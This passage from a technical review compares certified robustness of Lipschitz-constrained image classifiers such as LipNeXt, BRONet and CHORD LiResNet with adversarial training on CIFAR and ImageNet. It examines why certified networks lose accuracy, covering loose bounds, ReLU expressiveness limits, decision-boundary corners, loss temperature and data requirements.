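| Tiny-ImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | 83M | yes | 48.4 | 37.0 | 26.8 | 18.6 |

Increasing the size of LipNeXt networks improves accuracy mostly at small radii. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, doubling the parameters raises clean accuracy by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.5, but adds less than a point at the two larger radii. Without generated images, the 256M network is 2.6 points worse at 108/255 than the 64M one. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson attribute the drop in certified accuracy in larger networks to overfitting on a small dataset.

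At 108/255 on CIFAR-100, CHORD LiResNet has slightly higher certified accuracy than the largest LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, an AOL network from 2022 certifies 49.0% at that radius, more than any LipNeXt network, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

Neither these BRONet figures nor the LipNeXt ones include accuracy under attack, so the table ranks certified accuracies but can't be used to tell whether the newer certificates are any tighter.

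### The effect of generated images

Generated images raise certified accuracy by more than most changes of architecture. Hu, Leino and colleagues varied the training data of CHORD LiResNet and measured its certified accuracy at 36/255:

| Real to generated images in each batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
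| 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated images only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

The best mixture gained 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. The changes to the architecture gained 5.6 and 5.0 points, in networks whose training data already included some generated images. Comparing a network trained on generated images with one that wasn't can therefore make an ordinary architecture look much better than it is.

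Adding generated images helps more than improving their quality. With equal numbers of real and generated images, a better diffusion model added 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, and removing the 20% of images with the least reliable-looking labels added another 0.4. A classifier pretrained on 940 million images does the filtering, so the method also relies indirectly on data from outside CIFAR-10.

Hu, Leino and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for a robust boundary. They attacked only the final network, so their experiments don't show whether generated images also narrow the gap between certified and empirical accuracy.

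Brau and colleagues cite a result by Prach and Lampert that doubling the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. More data therefore has diminishing returns, because each further gain of this size requires doubling the training set again.

### ImageNet

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate ImageNet networks for Euclidean radii of 36/255 and 1, setting the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The two halves of the table therefore report results for different networks and do not form a single accuracy curve. All figures are percentages.

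| Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean (for 36/255) | Certified, 36/255 | Clean (for 1) | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83M | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

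At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high. At radius 36/255, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report a 3-point lead for LipNeXt over earlier work, but BRONet with generated images is only 0.5 points behind. LipNeXt uses no generated images, though it has more than 20 times as many parameters as BRONet.

The same Euclidean radius is a weaker requirement on a larger image. If a perturbation of length 36/255 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, each value changes by less than a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation of length 1 changes each value by about 0.66 of a step, almost the same as 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. By this measure, LipNeXt's 81.7% at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to its 22.4% at radius 1 on ImageNet, although ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes.

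To measure the effect of network size, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also trained on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave no further improvement (26.8%). For networks of one billion parameters, 32 layers gave the best result.

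### Certified networks and adversarial training

The best-known scores for adversarial training are measured in the maximum norm, so they can't be compared with these certificates. Brau and colleagues give the record on CIFAR-10 as 74% robust accuracy, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. Le and colleagues list 73.71% under AutoAttack, which rounds to the same figure, for a WideResNet-94-16 at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255.

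Neither this region nor the Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 contains the other. A maximum-norm change of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 12 times 36/255, but the Euclidean ball allows a single value to change by 36/255, which exceeds the maximum-norm limit of 8/255. A certified Euclidean radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 converts to a guaranteed maximum-norm radius of only 1.9/255.

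Both kinds of network have been measured on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The WideResNet-70-16 figures come from Le and colleagues. The two smoothing and CHORD LiResNet figures come from Hu, Leino and colleagues, who used a version of their network with lower clean accuracy for this radius.

| Network | Clean | At radius 0.5 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 95.54% | 84.97% | AutoAttack |
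| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 86.99% | 61.88% | AutoAttack |
| ResNet-18, LiST with offset 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | AutoAttack |
| Randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 91.2% | 65.5% | Certified with a stated probability |
| CHORD LiResNet | 74.3% | 52.2% | Certified |

BRONet and LipNeXt have no published figures in this comparison at a radius of 0.5. At 108/255, or about 0.42, their certified accuracies are 54.5% and 55.8%. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so these are the most they can reach at 0.5. The best LipNeXt is therefore at least 29 points below the WideResNet-70-16 at 0.5.

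None of these studies attacked LipNeXt, so it is unknown how much of this difference comes from loose certificates. There is partial evidence from CHORD LiResNet, whose version with 87.0% clean accuracy keeps 69.6% under AutoAttack at 108/255. Any adversarial example within that distance is also within 0.5, so the model's true robust accuracy at 0.5 is at most 69.6%. The WideResNet-70-16 leads it by at least 15 points under attack, and a tighter certificate could not remove that part of the difference.

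The ResNet-18 networks, which differ less in size, lead to the same conclusion. Under the same attack, the adversarially trained network is 8.8 points more accurate than the more robust LiST network, and its clean accuracy is 10 points higher. Among networks with about 87% clean accuracy, adversarial training leads by almost 19 points under attack. This comparison uses no certificates, so loose certificates cannot explain the gap. The architectures still differ, however, because the Lipschitz versions use orthogonal layers and different activations.

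Better attacks could still reduce adversarial training's lead, since they can lower the WideResNet's 84.97% but not a sound certifier's 52.2%. Smoothing falls in between at this radius, certifying 13 points more than CHORD LiResNet. At radius 1, that gap shrinks to less than 5 points, with 39.8% for the best smoothing result and 35.1% for CHORD LiResNet.

The available ImageNet figures cannot be compared in the same way because they use different norms. Le and colleagues list 59.68% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large transformer, at a maximum-norm radius of 4/255. This region contains the Euclidean ball of radius 4/255, but that radius is only a ninth of the smaller radius that LipNeXt certifies. Clean accuracy does not depend on the norm, and it is 78.62% for the Swin-L against 57.0% for LipNeXt.

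## Why certified networks still lose accuracy

A common explanation for the lower accuracy of certified networks is that Lipschitz bounds are loose. Mangal and colleagues distinguish two ways a loose bound could do harm. The certifier may reject images on which the network is robust. Training with a loose bound may also over-regularise the network, making it less accurate and less robust than it could be.

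At small radii, little of the accuracy loss comes from robust images that the certificate wrongly rejects. CHORD LiResNet fails to certify 21.9% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255. It misclassifies 13.0% of the test images without any attack, and AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for another 4.7%, so at most 4.2% are robust images without a certificate. Wrong rejections also do not affect clean accuracy, which is measured without certificates.

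Loose bounds must therefore cause most of the accuracy loss during training, which is possible only if three premises hold. First, a more accurate classifier that is also robust must exist. Second, the available bounds must be too loose to certify it, so that training steers away from it. Third, a tighter bound must let training find it with the same images and a network of the same size.

The best evidence for this comes from experiments that change only the bound. Huang and colleagues gained 3 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training with a local Lipschitz bound, but only half a point by applying the same bound after training. Bounds have become much tighter since then, but the loss remains. In SLL networks for CIFAR-10, the computed Lipschitz constant is at most 1.14 times the true one, yet the largest SLL network in the benchmark comparison reaches only 73.3% clean accuracy.

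### A tight certificate for every boundary

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proved that Lipschitz certification does not by itself rule out any decision boundary. For any classifier whose scores are Lipschitz functions of the input, other Lipschitz scores exist that give the same prediction on every input and whose certificates confirm every robust input at every radius.

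The construction extends the signed distance to any number of classes. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary. The predicted class gets the score d(x), and every other class gets 0. By the same argument as for the signed distance, each score difference F_i − F_j changes by at most the distance moved. The only new case is a move from an input x in class i to an input in a third class, where the difference is 0. The difference falls by d(x), and the move is at least that long because it crosses the boundary. The pairwise certificate therefore returns d(x), the true robust radius. For example, suppose class A covers a line up to 2, class B covers 2 to 5, and class C covers the rest. At 3, the scores are 0, 1 and 0, and the certified radius is 1, the distance to class A.

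The theorem takes the boundary as given, so it applies equally to a fragile network. The ResNet-56 discussed earlier has a boundary about 0.07 from one CIFAR-10 image, so even exact scores for that boundary could not certify a larger radius around the image. The theorem also does not establish how large a network must be to represent d(x), how many training images it needs, or whether gradient descent would find the right weights. Mangal and colleagues regard the result as grounds for optimism about Lipschitz training but acknowledge that such a function may not be practical to learn.

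### What ReLU networks cannot represent

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, identified an obstacle in the architecture. The network for |x| used earlier has a product bound of 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. They proved that, in the maximum norm, no ReLU network of any depth can compute this function with a smaller product bound.

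The proof tracks the slope of the network's output along a straight line through the input space. The output's intrinsic variability is the sum of all changes in slope plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. A linear function of slope 1 has variability 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying a ReLU never increases the variability, and a weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their variabilities. A network with product bound k therefore has variability of at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1, so its variability is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and a network that computes it must have k of at least 2.

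The product bound is looser for functions with more bends. A zigzag that alternates between slopes 1 and −1 at n turning points has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, but its variability is 2n + 2, so its product bound is at least n + 1. With nine turning points, the certified radii are at most a tenth of what the true constant would give.

Huster and colleagues extend the limit to Euclidean distance by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum-norm constant. This is false for a column of two ones, whose spectral norm is √2 and whose maximum-norm constant is 1. The limit of 2 still holds for |x| and a single hidden layer. The units active far to the right must together produce slope 1, and those active far to the left must together produce slope −1. If we multiply each unit's input weight by its output weight, the absolute values of these products therefore sum to at least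 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two layers' spectral norms is also at least 2.

On MNIST, Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product bound. Strengthening the penalty lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified region, even on the training images. Adding layers helped only slightly. The certificates improved when the researchers instead penalised a tighter bound that treats the two layers together. Along one line through the input space, the resulting network varied more than any network with the same product bound could. In this experiment, the loose bound had kept training from reaching a useful function.

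### Architectures that avoid the limit

Later architectures remove this obstacle. MaxMin represents |x| with a product bound of 1. A residual layer can do the same with a ReLU, because x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|. This layer is the simplest case of the CPL and SLL layers, which are both 1-Lipschitz.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a closed, bounded set of inputs. The proof, as Brau and colleagues outline it, needs two properties. First, for any two inputs and any two output values compatible with the Lipschitz constraint, some network must output those values at those inputs. Second, the maximum and minimum of any two networks must also be networks of the same kind, which sorting provides.

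These properties are enough. For any two inputs x and z, some network agrees with the target function at both. With x fixed, the minimum of finitely many such networks for different z agrees with the target at x and never exceeds it by more than a small error. The maximum of finitely many of these minima, for different x, is close to the target everywhere.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved a similar theorem in 2025 for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU activations, so whether ReLU is an obstacle depends on the architecture.

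Neither theorem fully covers the networks in the benchmark tables. Brau and colleagues point out that both concern a single output, whereas a classifier with many classes needs a list of scores. They also caution that the GroupSort proof uses the maximum norm. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) applies the GroupSort theorem to Euclidean inputs, but for networks whose first layer has rows of Euclidean length at most 1 and whose later layers limit the sum of absolute weights in each row. The paper's experiments use orthogonal matrices instead. Approximation theorems of this kind also allow a network of any size.

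### Corners in the decision boundary

Leino showed that certificates can miss robust points even when the Lipschitz constant is exact. ReLU and MaxMin networks are piecewise linear, so the points with a given margin form a surface made of flat pieces, while the points at a given distance from a corner in the boundary form a curved surface. For the score max(x₁, x₂) used earlier, the points at true distance ε from the boundary include a quarter circle, but the certified region has a square corner. Leino proved that no piecewise-linear scores with this boundary certify every robust point, even with exact local Lipschitz constants.

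In higher dimensions, the difference can be much larger. Suppose n flat pieces of the boundary meet at right angles, and consider the cube of side ε in the positive corner. The plain maximum certifies no point inside this cube. With two pieces, 79% of the cube is within ε of the boundary, but with ten pieces only 0.25% is, so nearly all the uncertified points are robust. Some are up to √n · ε from the boundary. Here n is the number of boundary pieces that meet near an image, not the number of pixels, and Leino did not measure how often such corners occur in image classifiers.

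He trained networks on two-dimensional points arranged around a right-angled corner so that a perfectly robust boundary existed at radius 0.5. Two hidden units are enough to represent that boundary. Networks with 2 and 20 hidden units left many points uncertified, while one with 200 certified nearly all. The smaller networks often blunted the corner, which moved the boundary. Training with a certificate that is loose at corners can therefore produce a less suitable boundary and lower clean accuracy without leaving many robust points uncertified. This is the strongest argument that the 4.2 points underestimate how much looseness matters.

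The factor of 100 in that experiment is not a minimum, though. After a suitable rotation, a MaxMin pair folds the plane along any chosen line, reflecting one side onto the other. Three layers of two units can fold it along the 45-degree line, then along the lines at 22.5 and 11.25 degrees, with the first coordinate as the output. The decision boundary is unchanged and the product bound is exactly 1. In the corner, the certified radius is at least cos 11.25°, or 98%, of the true radius, compared with 71% for the plain maximum.

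The same block also works on larger corners if it is applied to pairs of coordinates, then to pairs of the results, and so on. Ten rounds cover a corner of 1,024 pieces. The certified radius is then at least 82% of the true one, whereas the plain maximum can certify as little as 3%. Piecewise-linear networks of moderate size can therefore represent nearly tight scores, so the 200 units reflect what training found with a single hidden layer.

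Leino also raises a problem with generalisation. Training rounds off the scores only where a corner comes close to a training image, so a correct and robust prediction at an unseen image near a similar corner may lack a certificate.

He recommends smooth activations that also preserve gradient length, and notes that randomized smoothing, which produces curved surfaces, certifies more images than deterministic methods. But smoothing also leaves the base network unconstrained, which may explain its advantage instead. Entesari and colleagues used smooth activations in a CIFAR-10 network and left at most 1.3% of test images robust but uncertified, yet its clean accuracy was only 56%. This result shows that a tight certificate can coexist with low accuracy. It does not rule out a benefit from smoothness, because the network was small and its training penalised curvature.

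### A stricter limit in the maximum norm

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on certified robustness to maximum-norm perturbations that holds even with smooth activations. It applies to networks that constrain the norm of each layer and apply a 1-Lipschitz activation to each unit separately. They considered inputs of d zeros and ones, labelled by a rule that depends only on the number of ones, such as logical OR. For every such rule that gives both labels, they constructed a dataset on which no network of this type certifies a radius above 1/(2d), although the best possible radius is 1/2 for every d.

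A linear score for OR illustrates the problem. The all-zeros input has one label, and the d inputs with a single 1 have the other. In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constraint limits the sum of the absolute weights to 1, so at least one input value has a weight of at most 1/d. Turning that value on raises the score by at most 1/d, so a threshold halfway between the two scores gives a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). For the 784 values of an MNIST image, this is about 0.0006, while the usual test radius is 0.3. The score max(x₁, …, x_d) satisfies the same constraint but rises from 0 to 1, which gives a radius of 1/2.

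Zhang and colleagues also show that these networks can't approximate the maximum of d values between 0 and 1 with a worst-case error below 1/2 − 1/(2d). For ten values this is 0.45, close to the 0.5 error from always answering 1/2. Networks that sort values or compute maximum-norm distances avoid this limit. MaxMin networks avoid it only if they are deep enough, because some rules on zeros and ones require a depth proportional to d. Two layers of distance units can represent any such rule.

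SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues designed on this basis, achieved higher certified accuracy in the maximum norm than earlier Lipschitz networks on several datasets. Architecture therefore explains much of the earlier networks' poor performance in this norm. The theorem does not explain why the Euclidean networks in the benchmark tables lose accuracy.

### Temperature and margin

Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks are as expressive as ordinary networks for classification. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L produces a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions and the same true robust radii. The constraint alone therefore doesn't reduce accuracy. The rescaling doesn't enlarge any certificate either, because it shrinks the margins by the same factor as the Lipschitz constant.

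They attribute much of the reported drop in accuracy to the settings of the loss function. Their two-class cross-entropy multiplies the score by a number τ, the reciprocal of the temperature t in the earlier formula. Suppose two training images of opposite classes are 4.58 apart. A 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 4.58 between them, for example 2.29 at one and −2.29 at the other. With the usual τ = 1, each image still has a loss of 0.096 at these scores, so the loss keeps pushing training toward larger margins even where they are already ample. With τ = 10, the loss of these images is about 10⁻¹⁰, and training concentrates on images near the boundary.

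As τ approaches 0, the loss for an image with label y = ±1 and score f approaches ln 2 − τyf/2. Training then maximises the average certified radius, with the radius of a misclassified image counted as negative. This can lower accuracy even when the classes do not overlap. For example, suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, with 60% of the positive class at 0 and 40% at 2, and 40% of the negative class at 1 and 60% at 3. The best 1-Lipschitz score falls steadily from left to right, and its class averages differ by 1.4. Because it crosses zero only once, it misclassifies at least 20% of the data. A score that classifies every point correctly must rise between 1 and 2, and its class averages differ by less than 1.2.

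Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network (0.4 million parameters) by tuning these settings. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it fitted 99.96% of the training set. Such networks can therefore represent complicated decision boundaries. But the 88.2% is ordinary rather than certified accuracy, and both results are possible with very small margins.

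When Béthune and colleagues varied the settings on CIFAR-10, higher clean accuracy came with lower robust accuracy. Changing τ is equivalent to changing the permitted Lipschitz constant. In Chiron and colleagues' results, raising that constant from 4 to 128 gained about 10 points of clean accuracy but lost almost all certified accuracy at 36/255. A poor choice of τ can therefore explain why one network is less accurate than another with equally good certificates, but not why no setting comes close to 95% on both measures.

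### Are the classes far enough apart?

Standard datasets do not appear to make a loss of accuracy unavoidable at the usual radii. A loss would be unavoidable if two images of different classes were less than 2r apart, because no classifier can be correct on both and robust at radius r on both. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Half that distance is 2.29, about 16 times the test radius of 36/255. In the maximum norm, the corresponding half-distance is 0.196, about six times 8/255.

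*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes from similar measurements that the trade-off is not intrinsic. The paper also states that the main limitation of this argument is that the measurements cover particular images, while the guarantee would have to cover the distribution they come from. Very similar images with different labels may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set.

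Mangal and colleagues accept separation as the right assumption for robustness. They object to earlier theoretical examples of a trade-off because the classes in those examples overlap, so almost identical inputs can have different correct labels.

Separation between the classes implies that a robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned. Huster and colleagues prove existence by placing a cone-shaped score around every labelled image. This function classifies those images perfectly and certifies a radius of half the distance between the classes. They acknowledge that it would probably generalise poorly, since it is 0 away from the labelled images.

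### How much data robust learning needs

For any number n of training examples, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a family of two-class problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. They prove that a simple learning method finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on these problems, but that every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

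The inputs have d coordinates, where d is log₂ n rounded up, plus 7:

1. Choose each of the first d − 1 coordinates at random to be 1 or −1.
2. Determine the label from these coordinates with a rule φ that assigns 1 or −1 independently and at random to each possible pattern.
3. Set the last coordinate to a tiny number δ times the label.

The sign of the last coordinate predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker can erase it with a perturbation of length δ, so a robust classifier must use the pattern instead. The labels of some patterns reveal nothing about the others, so a learner can only guess on patterns it has not seen. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, d is 23 and there are about 4.2 million patterns. The examples cover at most 1.2% of them, so average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

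Different patterns are at least 2 apart, so the classes are well separated. The example therefore shows that well-separated classes don't guarantee robust learning. It also shows that ordinary and robust accuracy can diverge even without a Lipschitz bound.

Image labels are not random functions of the pixels, so we can infer little about CIFAR-10 from the theorem alone. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for the same mechanism in real images. They projected the images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation between them. Classifiers trained on these projections still had high clean accuracy, but a robust classifier can't rely on the information in these directions because small perturbations can overwrite it. This would also explain part of the loss in clean accuracy, since a robust network has to give up features that help an ordinary one.

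They also report that more training images reliably improved robust performance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At the CIFAR-10 rate mentioned earlier, about 5 points of certified accuracy per doubling of the training images, the 8.9 points that CHORD LiResNet gained from generated images equal the gain from slightly less than two doublings. If the trend continued, raising certified accuracy from 78% to 95% would take roughly 11 times as many images. The trend must level off eventually, and generated images may be less useful than new photographs.

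Prach and Lampert also found that 1-Lipschitz architectures can fit their training data robustly but fail to do so on test data. In 2018, Huster and colleagues had instead blamed underfitting, since their training and validation certificates were similar and extra capacity hardly helped. The two findings are compatible, because Huster and colleagues penalised the product bound of ReLU networks, while Prach and Lampert used AOL and CPL layers with MaxMin activations. Better architectures may have removed the underfitting and exposed the gap between training and test robustness.

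### Model size

Mangal and colleagues cite several studies in which robust models need more capacity than ordinary ones. Adding capacity to a Lipschitz network is difficult, partly because the linear residual branches that keep the bound tight are less expressive than ordinary residual branches.

The LipNeXt results show that capacity still matters, but its effect depends on the training data. On CIFAR-10, a larger network certifies more images at every radius when training includes generated images, but fewer at 108/255 when it does not. A shortage of capacity alone would not explain that drop. Doubling the size of the ImageNet network gives a small gain, and it remains unclear whether such networks lack data, useful features or a better way to use their parameters.

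Prach and Lampert mention a large comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers in which methods with very different memory and computing needs reached similar robust accuracies. This also suggests that the choice of layer is not the main cause of the lost accuracy today, though all the methods compared share the Lipschitz constraint.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The most informative missing number is certified accuracy on the training images, reported next to the test figures. The explanations predict different combinations:

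| Main cause | Certified accuracy on training images | Uncertified test images | Change that should help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier rejects robust images | low | mostly survive a complete verifier | a tighter certifier, without retraining |
| Loose bound distorts training | low | mostly have adversarial examples | a tighter bound during training |
| Architecture or size | low | mostly have adversarial examples | a different or larger network |
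| Loss settings | low | mostly have adversarial examples | a different temperature or offset |
| Too little data | high | mostly have adversarial examples | more images |
| Corners near unseen images | high | mostly survive a complete verifier | smoother scores or more images |

If certified accuracy is low on the training images, any of three causes could explain it, and separating them would require changing one at a time. High certified accuracy on those images would point to poor generalisation. Prach and Lampert's finding that robust architectures can overfit favours the data explanation on small datasets. The CHORD LiResNet breakdown also favours it at radius 36/255, where errors and successful attacks account for at least 17.7 of the 21.9 uncertified percentage points. At 108/255, however, up to 16.1 of the 46.5 uncertified points could be images on which the network is robust, so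 a loose certifier could matter much more.

Robust classification is evidently hard even without certificates. Adversarial training uses no Lipschitz bound, yet its record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm is only 74%. According to a scaling law that Brau and colleagues cite, approaching the estimated plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used.

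A lack of data cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Chiron and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 was more accurate than their most robust LiST network on the same dataset, both with and without an attack. The Lipschitz constraint, the layers that enforce it or the training loss must also reduce accuracy. If the difference disappeared when both kinds of network were trained on increasingly large sets of images, the constrained networks would just need more data. A constant difference would suggest that the architecture or the training method is responsible.
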